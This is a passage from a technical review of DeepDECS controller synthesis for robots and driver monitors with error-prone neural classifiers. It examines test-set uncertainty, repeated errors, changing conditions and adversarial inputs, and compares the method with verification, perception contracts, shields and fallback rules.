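The size of the test set is also unexplained. The confusion matrices contain 49,000 examples, but the description of the data implies only 4,000 in the 2024 paper and 2,400 in the 2022 version. The error rates in the two versions agree to two decimal places, both with and without the confidence check. Both versions therefore probably report results from the same network and test set, and neither description matches that test set.

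This matters because the calculated probabilities of success depend on these counts. If the 49,000 examples included some of the training data, the classifier's measured error rates would probably be too low. If they came from new simulations, the larger test set would make the estimates more precise. The low share of collision courses would be consistent with simulations in which the two classes had not been balanced, but this is only a guess. Calinescu and colleagues say on the project website that the models, networks and datasets for both systems are publicly available, so other researchers should be able to check where the examples came from.

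### Tests outside the model

Most of the evidence comes from the same Markov chains used to synthesize the controllers, so it cannot show how well those chains describe the robot or the driver.

In a separate test reported in the 2022 version, Calinescu and colleagues ran each Pareto-optimal controller in their robot simulator on 100 journeys of each length (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). They compared the average journey time and collision frequency with the model's predictions. The differences shrank rapidly as the journeys became longer.

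Random variation should shrink as the journey gets longer. If a robot completes each leg safely with probability 0.9, the share of safe legs has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 100 waypoints and 0.3 points over 10,000. An error in the model would not shrink, so the result supports the model as a description of the simulator.

But the simulator had also supplied the classifier's training data and the model's travel times. The model assumes that each new look is independent of the last. If the simulator generated a new agent each time the robot waited, the test relied on the same assumption and could not have revealed an error in it. The 2022 version does not specify whether the simulator did this, and the 2024 paper omits the test.

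Neither version reports testing the driver monitor's controllers outside the model. The network's data came from real people, but no driver received alerts from a synthesised controller. Such a test would be valuable because the model assumes that drivers respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. No one ran the robot's controllers on a physical robot either.

Fan and Lin have since applied the method to the same robot problem. They extended DeepDECS into SADEEPDECS ("self-adaptive DeepDECS"), which updates the network when conditions change, measures the new network's errors and synthesises a new controller from them. This is independent evidence that others can use the method, but it is not a replication, because Fan and Lin trained their own classifier and did not set out to reproduce the original fronts. There appears to be no published replication of either case study.

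## When the guarantee holds and when it fails

Every controller that DeepDECS returns satisfies the constraints in the augmented Markov chain. For the robot, the chain reaches "done" without a collision with probability at least 0.9. To conclude the same about the real robot, a designer has to assume that the chain describes it correctly. The classifier's error rates in operation must match the estimates, its errors must be independent from one look to the next, the environment probabilities must be right, and the states must include everything that can cause a collision. Calinescu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the assumed operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. They warn that if the test set does not represent these conditions, the controllers may be suboptimal or violate the constraints.

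For the robot, the test set's finite size is a minor problem, but repeated errors and a gap in the model can be serious.

### Error rates from a finite test set

Calinescu and colleagues describe the classifier's uncertainty as aleatory, meaning it is due to chance and more knowledge cannot reduce it. This is true of a network's errors once its training has ended. But the error rates are estimates, and more test data would make them more precise.

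The classifier missed 533 of the 5,621 collision courses in the test set, so its estimated miss rate *m* is 0.0948. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

*m* ± 1.96 √(*m*(1 − *m*)/5,621) = 0.0948 ± 0.0077,

or 8.7 to 10.2 per cent. If *f* is the rate of false alarms, a robot that has no runtime checks and waits after every alarm succeeds with probability

1 − 0.2*m* / (0.8 + 0.2*m* − 0.6*f*).

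The table shows how the interval for *m* affects this robot and the fastest robot that meets the 0.9 minimum, which waits after 66.9 per cent of alarms. The last column assumes a test set of 4,000 inputs with the same proportions, including about 459 collision courses.

| Controller | Estimated success | Range with 5,621 collision courses | Range with 459 collision courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits after every alarm | 0.972 | 0.970–0.974 | 0.965–0.980 |
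| Waits after 66.9% of alarms | 0.900 | 0.899–0.901 | 0.896–0.904 |

The first controller is safe enough even with the smaller test set. The second breaks the constraint if the true miss rate is at all above the estimate, which is about as likely as not. A larger test set would make the shortfall smaller but hardly less likely. Optimisation leads to such controllers because any margin above 0.9 makes a controller slower, so the fastest permitted controller has none. It also favours controllers that rely on error rates underestimated by chance, as in the earlier random-check example.

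Protecting the robot against sampling error adds little time. The designer can require a success probability of 0.9 at the upper ends of the intervals for both error rates, 10.2 per cent for misses and 22.8 per cent for false alarms. Each upper end falls below the true rate in about 2.5 per cent of test sets, so both are high enough in about 95 per cent. The robot then has to wait after 67.6 per cent of alarms instead of 66.9, which adds about 0.015 time units. The grid search happens to provide a larger margin, because its nearest safe value is 70 per cent.

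### Interval models of perception

An interval Markov decision process applies the same idea to a whole model, and the model checker finds the lowest probability of success that the ranges allow.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that confidence intervals alone may be too narrow, because a single state of the model covers many real situations and the network may perform differently in each. Their case study is a car with automatic emergency braking. Suppose one state covers all obstacles between 10 and 20 metres away, and the detector finds 98 per cent of obstacles at the near end but only 80 per cent at the far end. An average of 89 per cent would be too optimistic for a car that is still 20 metres from an obstacle.

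Cleaveland and colleagues use logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the detection results, to estimate how much the detection probability varies within each state. They combine this estimate with confidence intervals and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, meaning it does not overstate the system's safety. They tested the method with an artificial detector and with YOLO11, an object-detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their models were conservative in these tests, but simpler ones were not.

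The robot's "collision course" class also covers very different situations. In simulation, agents started at random positions, but in a warehouse they might mostly appear at close range from behind shelves. The miss rate could then differ from the measured one, even with the same network.

An interval can also have two meanings. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) distinguishes an unknown value that stays fixed for the whole run from one that may change at every step. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin has to land heads and then tails. If the probability is fixed, the chance of this is at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it can change between flips, the chance may be as low as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

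Interval models usually make the second assumption, so they can be too pessimistic, but they also cover error rates that drift during a run. For the robots in the table, both assumptions give the same worst case, because a high miss rate is bad at every look.

### Designs that tolerate variation

RODES, short for "robust design synthesis", accounts for variation in parameter values during the search. *Efficient synthesis of robust models for stochastic systems* (Calinescu, Češka and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from mechanical and electrical engineering, where designers specify a tolerance for each part. A design in RODES is a small box of parameter values instead of a single point. The tolerance determines how far each parameter may move from the centre of the box, as a fraction of its full range. A design is acceptable only if every point in its box satisfies the constraints.

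For each box, a program computes safe bounds on the objectives. RODES then calculates the design's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (product of the widths of the objectives' ranges) / (volume of the box).

In the running example, a producer sends requests to a consumer through two buffers, and the faster buffer loses some of them. The objectives are to maximise the number of requests delivered and the probability that both buffers are at least half full. The boxes of these three designs are the same size.

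| Design | Requests delivered | Probability of good buffer use | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 416.9–439.7 | 0.898–0.981 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 407.1–423.1 | 0.891–0.962 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 384.8–413.1 | 0.750–0.823 | 27.3 |

Calinescu, Češka and colleagues compare these designs by their worst values. Design 1 is better than design 2 on both objectives, so ordinary Pareto dominance would eliminate design 2. But design 1 is only about 2 per cent better on the first objective and 1 per cent better on the second, and design 2 is much less sensitive.

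RODES therefore uses sensitivity-aware dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and also meets one of two conditions:

- It is better on at least one objective by more than a chosen fraction ε.
- It is better on at least one objective by any amount, and is no more sensitive.

With ε = 0.05, design 2 stays on the front, but design 3 drops off because every other design beats it by more than 5 per cent on both objectives.

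Calinescu, Češka and colleagues tested RODES on this system, and also on a model of Google's file system and a cluster of workstations. With ordinary dominance and the smallest tolerance, the fronts contained highly sensitive designs. Raising ε added alternatives that were only slightly worse but more robust. In the buffer example with a tolerance of 1 per cent, the average number of requests delivered stayed between 369 and 372 for all three values of ε. For the file system, they found that storing many chunks of data on each server made a design sensitive.

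The sensitivity formula multiplies the widths, so a design whose safety varied widely could still get a good score if its speed hardly varied. Designers of safety-critical systems should therefore set a minimum for safety as a constraint, which RODES enforces throughout the box.

None of the three systems had a learned component, and all the models were continuous-time Markov chains, in which events can happen at any moment. A designer would apply the idea to the robot by setting tolerances for the error rates and environment probabilities and searching over the waiting probabilities. Calinescu, Češka and colleagues suggest that parameter lifting could extend their method to discrete-time models.

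### Errors that repeat

The DeepDECS model assumes that the network's errors are independent from one look to the next. A real network normally gives the same output for the same input, so if the other agent has barely moved since the last look, the five input numbers are almost the same and the network will probably repeat any mistake it made.

The earlier example of a robot that looks twice at an agent on a steady course assumed independent errors. The table compares independent errors with errors that always repeat.

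| True situation | Errors in two looks | Independent | Always repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | At least one miss | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Collision course | Two misses | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Clear | At least one false alarm | 39.8% | 22.4% |
| Clear | Two false alarms | 5.0% | 22.4% |

Assuming that errors are independent when they in fact repeat can overstate or understate a controller's risk. A robot that sets off after its first "clear" report can collide after one miss. If the agent stays on a collision course for both looks, independent errors give the robot two chances to miss, so the model overstates its risk. A robot that sets off only after two "clear" reports must miss twice to collide, and the model understates its risk by a factor of ten. Even if the second look repeats the first report only half the time and is otherwise independent, the probability of two misses is still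 5.2 per cent.

Repeated false alarms also cause delay. Suppose an agent stays nearby for ten looks without ever being on a collision course, and the robot waits after each alarm. With independent errors, the robot waits 0.29 times on average, which takes 1.4 time units. If every later report repeats the first, the robot waits 2.2 times on average, which takes 11.2 time units.

Confidence intervals on the classifier's overall error rate do not account for errors that depend on earlier errors. An interval of 8.7 to 10.2 per cent describes how often the classifier misses a collision course overall, but after one miss, the probability of missing the same agent again could be close to 100 per cent. An interval model would cover this only if its range included the error rate after every possible history.

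A designer can measure the dependence between errors by testing the classifier on recordings of whole encounters and counting how often one error follows another. The model's state can then include the previous error, while the controller still receives only the reports and check results. A second sensor of a different kind may also help if its errors have different causes.

Dependence between examples can make the confidence intervals too narrow. If the 5,621 collision courses came from only 562 encounters, with about ten nearly identical moments from each, they would provide little more information than 562 independent examples. The interval for the miss rate would then widen to about 7.1 to 11.9 per cent.

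### Changing conditions

Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. The summer test set no longer represents the images the system receives.

Designers who know which conditions to expect can measure the errors separately in each. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of a taxiway. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but 54 per cent of dark ones.

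A scenario is a period of fixed length in one condition, such as 20 time steps in bright light. For each scenario, the method computes two things for every starting state: the probability of failing during the scenario, and the probabilities of ending it in each of the other states. It can then combine scenarios without analysing the whole sequence again. In a small example, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, the probability of failure is 0.1. Over two such scenarios, a system that starts in state 1 therefore fails with probability

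0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft deviates too far from the centreline over 40 time steps, assuming that it starts on the centreline and correctly aligned with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
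| Bright and dark data pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model randomly samples bright or dark conditions at every step, in proportion to the number of images of each kind. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. The errors are again dependent, because an aircraft that has just misread a dark taxiway will probably still be in the dark at the next step.

The method can also handle conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose that each scenario fails with probability at most ε when it starts from any condition in a permitted set, and that a system that survives always ends within that set. Then the probability of failure over *k* scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, so the limit for ten scenarios is 9.6 per cent. If any scenario may be dark, ε is 0.306 and the limit is 97 per cent, so a designer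 would have to improve the network or keep the aircraft off dark taxiways.

This method checks an existing controller, but a designer could instead synthesise a separate DeepDECS controller for each condition if the system can detect which one applies. Either way, someone has to list the conditions in advance and collect data for each. The checking method also assumes that the error rates depend only on the current condition and state, but real light fades gradually.

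A designer moving a system to a new environment may first want to know whether the old model still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build an interval model from data in one environment and compute a lower bound on the probability of safety. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with a certain confidence, the system is safe with at least a certain probability.

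Suppose the robot moves to another warehouse, where its classifier misses 20 of the first 200 collision courses. This agrees well with the original miss rate, but 200 examples are too few to be sure the rate is the same. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand and the false-alarm rate is unchanged, the designer can choose between these guarantees for the robot that waits after every alarm.

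| Highest miss rate allowed by the model | Guaranteed success | Confidence that the new miss rate is within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2% | 0.970 | 50% |
| 15% | 0.957 | 98% |

Allowing a wider range reduces the guaranteed success only slightly but makes the guarantee much more likely to apply. Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that estimates its position from images as it tries to climb a steep hill. They report that the method reliably distinguished environments like the original from changed ones.

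### Deliberate attacks

A test set drawn from normal operation measures the classifier's error rate when nobody is trying to cause errors. An attacker can search for inputs that the classifier misclassifies and produce them on purpose, so an error that is rare in the test set can happen every time.

If an attacker made the classifier report "clear" on every collision course, the robot that waits after every alarm would succeed with probability 0.77 instead of 0.972. An attacker who also controlled the other agent could put the robot on a collision course at every look, and the robot would always collide.

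The local robustness check gives some protection against an attacker who changes an input by less than 0.05, but none against larger changes. If an input changed by less than 0.05 passes the check, the original input would have produced the same report. A robot that proceeds only after "clear" reports that pass the check is therefore safe from new errors caused by these small changes, although an attacker could still delay it by making inputs fail the check.

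Engineers can search for inputs that the network handles wrongly by adding disturbances designed to fool it. As Cleaveland and colleagues note, such tests find individual inputs but do not cover the continuous range around them. An attacker may still succeed even if the tests find nothing.

A designer can instead calculate how much interference a controller could withstand. If an attacker can force a miss on a fraction α of collision courses, the miss rate becomes α + (1 − α) × 0.095. If nothing else changes, the robot that waits after every alarm still meets the 0.9 minimum for α up to about 0.30. The fastest permitted controller in the first table cannot withstand any interference.

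### Gaps in the model and the requirements

The environment probabilities are also estimates, and can be less certain than the classifier's error rates. Calinescu and colleagues give a probability of 0.25 that a nearby agent is on a collision course, but no confidence interval or number of records used to estimate it. If the estimate came from 300 encounters, its 95 per cent interval would be about 0.20 to 0.30. The robot that waits after 66.9 per cent of alarms would then succeed with a probability between 0.877 and 0.922, a range about twenty times as wide as that from uncertainty about the miss rate. To meet the minimum even if the collision-course probability were 0.30, the robot would have to wait after 77 per cent of alarms, which adds about 0.2 time units.

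Old records may also be misleading because the new controller can change how others behave. For example, workers who learn that the robot always stops for them may cross its path more often.

A state missing from the model can be harder to notice than a wrong number. In the robot model, the robot always detects a nearby agent and can only misjudge its course. If the sensors failed to detect 5 per cent of nearby agents, the robot would set off in those cases without checking for a collision course, and the model has no state for this.

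| Controller | Success in the model | Success if the robot overlooks 5% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Waits after every alarm | 0.972 | 0.960 |
| Waits until it sees nobody | 1 | 0.958 |

The controller that is perfectly safe in the original model is now slightly less safe than the faster one, because it looks more often before setting off and each look is another chance to overlook an agent. Searching for better parameters in the original model cannot reveal this problem. Designers have to look for missing events by reviewing the model with people who know the system and comparing its predictions with trials of the real robot.

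Another remedy is to learn the model from data. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, assume that a system's equations are unknown but recordings of its behaviour are available. They estimate how likely each next state is, giving more weight to recorded cases that resemble the current one. They use these estimates to build an interval Markov decision process and synthesise a controller.

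The estimates provably approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows, but this guarantee is only asymptotic, so it does not certify the result for a particular finite dataset. Convergence can also be slow. The error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(3+*d*)), where *n* is the amount of data and *d* is the number of state variables. Halving the error would take 32 times as much data with two variables and 256 times as much with five. The designer must still choose which variables to record, so the method cannot discover a cause that nobody measured.

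Even if the model is perfect, the requirement that the controller satisfies may not express what the designer wanted. The driver monitor must keep the expected risk at or below 100 per trip. That limit permits a risk of 0 on nine trips out of ten and 1,000 on the tenth, when the driver could be inattentive for almost 17 minutes. A designer who wants to prevent such trips should limit the probability that the risk exceeds some level. The model must then record the accumulated risk in its state, which makes the model larger.

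### Monitoring and renewed synthesis

Conditions can change after deployment, so Calinescu and colleagues propose, as future work, a monitor that restarts DeepDECS with new data when the system leaves its operational design domain. Fan and Lin have since taken this up with a self-adaptive version of DeepDECS.

The monitor must first detect the change. The simplest signal is the frequency of alarms, which should be about 39 per cent when another agent is nearby. If the classifier suddenly missed almost every collision course, the frequency would fall to about 19 per cent, and a hundred observations would be enough to detect the drop. However, the frequency would stay at 39 per cent if the miss rate rose to 40 per cent and the false-alarm rate rose to 33 per cent. The probability of success for the robot that waits after every alarm would then be only 0.88.

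To detect such a change, the monitor needs data on which reports were wrong. The robot could keep tracking the other agent after each report and work out later whether their paths would have crossed. If the miss rate doubled, a hundred collision courses would produce about 19 misses instead of 9 or 10, a difference unlikely to occur by chance. If another agent is on a collision course in one look out of five, collecting this evidence would take about 500 looks, during which the robot would be less safe than intended.

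Estimating the new error rates also requires new test data, and a small set collected quickly gives wide confidence intervals. The first controller after a change should therefore have a larger safety margin than the original. Collecting and labelling the data may well take longer than synthesis, which took less than an hour for each of the robot's set-ups.

In the meantime, the robot can wait until it sees nobody nearby. Waiting does not depend on the classifier, but its safety still depends on how reliably the sensors detect other agents. It also raises the expected time per leg from 12.32 to 29.95 time units if other agents are as common as before.

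## Synthesis compared with other ways to make such systems safe

Synthesis leaves the classifier unchanged and adapts the controller to its errors. Engineers could instead check a controller they wrote themselves, state which errors the controller can tolerate, prove properties of the network, or add a component that blocks dangerous actions. The choice depends on what they can model and measure, and on whether they need a guarantee about average or worst-case behavior.

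### The argument for synthesis

The case for synthesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier will sometimes be wrong.
2. Engineers can measure how often it is wrong.
3. The decision logic is small enough to model.
4. Engineers can therefore choose the logic so that the risk of the whole system stays within a set bound.

For the robot, improving the classifier can help more than searching for a better controller. If the classifier missed 3.4 per cent of collision courses instead of 9.5 per cent, a robot that waited after every alarm would succeed with probability 0.99 and take about 12.4 time units. With the present classifier and the confidence check, the best controller with that probability of success takes 16.2 time units. But the better classifier would still make mistakes that the controller has to allow for, and a team needs a model of the whole system to know that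 it should aim for 3.4 per cent.

As the previous section described, error rates measured on a test set may not hold in operation. This is rarely a reason to prefer the alternatives below, because most of them also depend on test data. Some changes also do less harm than others. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes changes in how often the system enters each state from changes in how often the network misreads a given state. A new controller causes only the first kind, so error rates measured separately for each true state remain valid. Snow or a new camera causes the second kind, and then only new data or a safety margin can help.

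The premise that the decision logic is small is true of the robot, which either waits or proceeds. It is less plausible for larger systems, because the number of states grows quickly. However, the model needs to include only what is relevant to the requirements. The robot's model leaves out its motors, its battery and the shape of the warehouse. The engineers may also leave out something that can cause a collision.

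Even if all three premises are true, synthesis may not be necessary. An engineer could make the robot wait after every alarm and calculate a success probability of 0.972, which already meets the 0.9 minimum. Synthesis would reduce the expected time by about 8 per cent, from 12.32 to 11.29, while still meeting that minimum. It is more valuable for the driver monitor, which has 262,144 possible controllers, too many to compare by hand. The premises also leave open whether any controller can meet the bound with the given classifier. If none can, the team has to change the classifier, the machine or the task.

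### Verifying a finished controller

The most direct alternative uses the same kind of model, but an engineer designs the controller. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network from the previous section. Several of the researchers had also worked on DeepDECS. The aircraft must not stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

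TaxiNet estimates position and heading as continuous numbers. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position into five bands and the heading into three so that they could treat the network as a classifier. They then counted its errors on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing.

| True heading | Reported: straight | Reported: left | Reported: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
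| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network recognised 96 per cent of left headings but only 52 per cent of right ones, possibly because of the camera's position. Dividing each row of the network's confusion matrix by its total gives the probabilities for a Markov chain, which also contains a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The chain's size does not depend on the network's, and the engineers need no model of the camera.

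They also added a runtime guard. Ordinary confidence and robustness checks did not suit this network, so they used a program to find patterns in the network's internal values that accompany large errors. One pattern occurred for 755 of 5,554 images, and the network was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on all 755. When an image produces one of the selected patterns, the system takes another picture. After ten such images in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

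About 82 per cent of the images passed the guard. The accuracies in the table are from the extended version of the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues. The study shows the failure probabilities only in charts, so the last two rows are calculated from its published model, for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, heads straight and makes three moves.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
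| Position band correct | 62% | 66% |
| Heading correct | 70% | 76% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves both risks, although it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the model's assumptions favour the guard: each new picture passes with probability 0.82 regardless of whether the last one passed, and the aircraft does not move between pictures. As a result, the calculated probability of handing over to the pilot is only of the order of one in a million. If every failed picture were followed only by more failures, the system would hand over on 18 per cent of its moves.

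PRISM checked a much longer run of the model in under a tenth of a second. Computing confidence intervals for the result took far longer: the tool could not go beyond three moves within two hours, and even for three moves Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. They advise readers to treat the analysis as describing the average case, not the worst. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and used the confusion matrices to retrain the network.

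Verification shows how risky a controller is, but not how to improve it. In this model, when the aircraft is already centred and straight, it turns right on 27 per cent of its moves, mostly because the network wrongly reports that it is heading left. In the model without the guard, going straight after a report of "centred, heading left" almost eliminates the risk of turning too far within three moves. However, it raises the risk of leaving the taxiway from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, because the aircraft no longer corrects some genuine left headings. With 15 possible reports and three actions, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, deterministic controllers, which a synthesis program could search for better compromises.

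### Contracts for perception

Engineers can state which perception errors the rest of the system tolerates, instead of calculating how often such errors cause harm. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes this as assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the whole system is safe if the perception component stays within certain limits. It also mentions earlier work that derives the weakest such limits from the system's requirements and what is known about its other components.

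*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for a perception contract. The contract must allow every output that the real perception component can produce, at least in the relevant part of the environment. The system must also stay within its safe states when the contract replaces that component in the model.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. It steers back whenever its camera network estimates an offset of more than 0.5 metres, and it can drift another 0.2 metres before the correction takes effect. If the estimate is wrong by at most *e* metres, the true offset never exceeds 0.7 + *e* metres, so the car is safe as long as *e* is at most 0.3. The camera team can test the network against this limit without knowing anything else about the controller.

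Such a proof covers every sequence of errors within the limit, including repeated errors and errors that an attacker chooses. This is a major advantage over the Markov chain, which assumes independent errors. The weak point is the limit, because a contract assumes a bound on the accuracy of perception, as Peper and colleagues note. If engineers infer the bound from data, a rare image may still violate it, and the proof does not cover what happens next.

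Contracts suit errors that vary in size, such as a distance that is wrong by 20 centimetres, but the robot's classifier is either right or wrong. A contract that rules out all collisions would have to forbid the classifier from ever reporting "clear" when the robot is on a collision course, a mistake it makes in 9.5 per cent of cases. The robot therefore needs a contract that limits how often errors occur, which again requires a probabilistic model.

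In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) describe a related method that works at runtime. It uses the network's output to compute a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. They tested it on a quadcopter, using a controller that took the whole set into account. The quadcopter landed safely on its pad despite the perception errors, but failed to do so with a controller that didn't use the set.

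### Learning from counterexamples

A confusion matrix gives little weight to rare errors, even if they are the ones that cause accidents. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, look for these errors directly and construct a simple perception model and a controller together. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Design a controller that is safe according to the current perception model, which at first assumes no errors.
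2. Search a detailed simulator for situations in which this controller fails.
3. Group the perception errors from those failures, and add each group to the perception model as a range of possible errors.
4. Design a new controller, and stop when the search finds no more failures.

In the first test, a car used a camera to estimate its distance from the centre of the lane and a compass to measure its direction. The first controller relied more on the camera than on the compass. After only 11 failed runs, the method produced a controller that responded about six times as strongly to direction as to the camera's estimate. These failures were so unusual that none had appeared in randomly generated simulations.

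In the second test, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. The first controller used the network's estimate of the distance to the cones when that estimate was below 25 metres, and sometimes braked too early. The search also showed that the network performed badly when a broken-down car nearby was similar in colour to the cones. The final controller, based on 40 failed runs, used only estimates below 16.5 metres.

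The method needs no error rates, and its failed runs show engineers what to fix. But it relies on a realistic simulator and on an expert who chooses the variables in the simple model. Its result is also weaker than a proof because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, a search may find no failures even when some exist. In their perception model, they assume zero error in any region where the search found no failures, so a region that the search neglected looks safe.

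### Proofs about the network itself

Analysts can also keep the actual network in the model. Starting from a set of possible situations, a program calculates every output the network could give, every action the controller could then take, and every situation that could follow. It repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets contains a dangerous situation, the system is safe whichever of the original situations it starts in. This method doesn't require error rates or the assumption that errors are independent.

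According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, such proofs exist for systems with a few sensor readings but become intractable for images. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers, and the proof would also need a mathematical model of how the camera turns each situation into an image. One method they describe verifies a camera-based vehicle, but only for a given three-dimensional scene and one camera model.

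The robot's classifier is a more realistic candidate, with five inputs and about 1,000 parameters. A proof that the robot never collides would still fail, because the classifier is known to miss some collision courses. The analysis might instead identify distances and speeds at which the classifier never misses one. A controller could treat "clear" reports as correct in those conditions and use measured error rates elsewhere.

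### Shields

A shield is a separate component that stops a controller from taking dangerous actions. The controller can then be a large network, without anyone having to analyse it, and can be trained by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the controller a list of safe actions before each decision, and the other replaces the controller's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

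A program computes their shield from a simplified model of the environment and a requirement that some bad event never happens. It finds all the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield forbids any action that could lead out of this set. For example, the shield makes a car slow down while braking can still keep it from going over a cliff. The controller is free to do anything else. The safety guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the environment can do.

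This shield also depends on the state of the environment, which a network may estimate incorrectly. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states instead of one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

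Sometimes no action is safe in every state the system might be in, and the system gets stuck. In a simulated taxiing task, Scarbro and colleagues found that requiring the sets of possible states to be more reliable led to fewer failures but more stuck runs. They left a guarantee for whole runs with imperfect perception to future work.

Scarbro and Mangal's shield also uses earlier reports, keeping a running estimate of how likely each state is. Because the network's error rates are uncertain, the shield calculates a range of estimates and allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability throughout the range. Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields with a trained controller on simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps. The table gives each shield's results at the setting with the fewest failures.

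| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All reports, fixed error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All reports, ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. The network's reports are too unreliable, and blocking actions does not supply the missing information. In a separate comparison, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs but got stuck in 85.5 per cent.

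The formal guarantee was weaker still. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In simulation, 66 per cent of runs at this setting avoided failure. The version with ranges was also too slow for models with 82 and 344 states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies only one available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, Tempest, which builds on Storm.

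A shield of this kind limits the risk of each decision rather than the risk of the whole journey, which synthesis limits. This difference matters for the robot. Suppose a shield lets the robot proceed only if the probability that the way is clear, given the report and the confidence check, is at least some threshold, and the robot proceeds whenever the shield allows it.

| Required probability of a clear way | Robot proceeds after | Success | Expected time |
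|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All "clear" reports, and alarms that failed the check | 0.869 | 10.84 |
| 0.9 | All "clear" reports | 0.972 | 12.32 |
| 0.95 | "Clear" reports that passed the check | 0.988 | 14.01 |

A designer who wants a success probability of 0.9 cannot simply set the threshold to 0.9. No threshold gives the synthesised controller with an expected time of 11.29, because that controller waits after only some of the alarms that failed the check. An advantage of a shield is that it still works if the engineers replace the controller.

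### Falling back on a safe action

Many systems use a simpler rule, which is to do something known to be safe when the network's output seems uncertain. Scarbro and colleagues list several options for a system that gets stuck, including taking another reading, stopping and alerting a human operator. The robot could wait unless it receives a "clear" report that passed the confidence check. This behaves the same as the strictest shield in the table, so it succeeds with probability 0.988 and takes 14.01 time units.

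The rule is easy to explain and needs no search. It is Pareto-optimal among controllers that use the report and this check for a designer who wants that level of safety, but it wastes about 2.7 time units per leg if a safety level of 0.9 is enough.

A fallback needs a safe action. A robot in a warehouse can usually wait, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a pilot or driver needs time to take over. A fallback also fails when the network is confident and wrong, as the robot's classifier was for about a third of the collision courses it missed.

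### One "clear" report

If the robot has no runtime checks, another agent is nearby, and the classifier reports "clear", there is still a 4 per cent chance that the robot is on a collision course. The approaches handle this report differently.

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Synthesis | The robot proceeds if the required success probability is 0.9. If it is 0.99, the robot waits after 86 per cent of such reports. |
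| Verification | The robot follows the engineer's rule. If it proceeds after every "clear" report and waits after every alarm, the calculated success probability is 0.972. |
| Contract | The classifier violates any contract that forbids missed collision courses, so the engineers must change the system before using it. |
| Counterexamples | The robot proceeds unless the search found a failure in a similar situation. |
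| Proof about the network | The robot can safely trust the report if the proof rules out a miss for inputs like this one. Otherwise, the proof does not help. |
| Shield | The robot may proceed if the required probability of a clear way is at most 0.96. |
| Fallback | The robot proceeds, because nothing has signalled uncertainty. |

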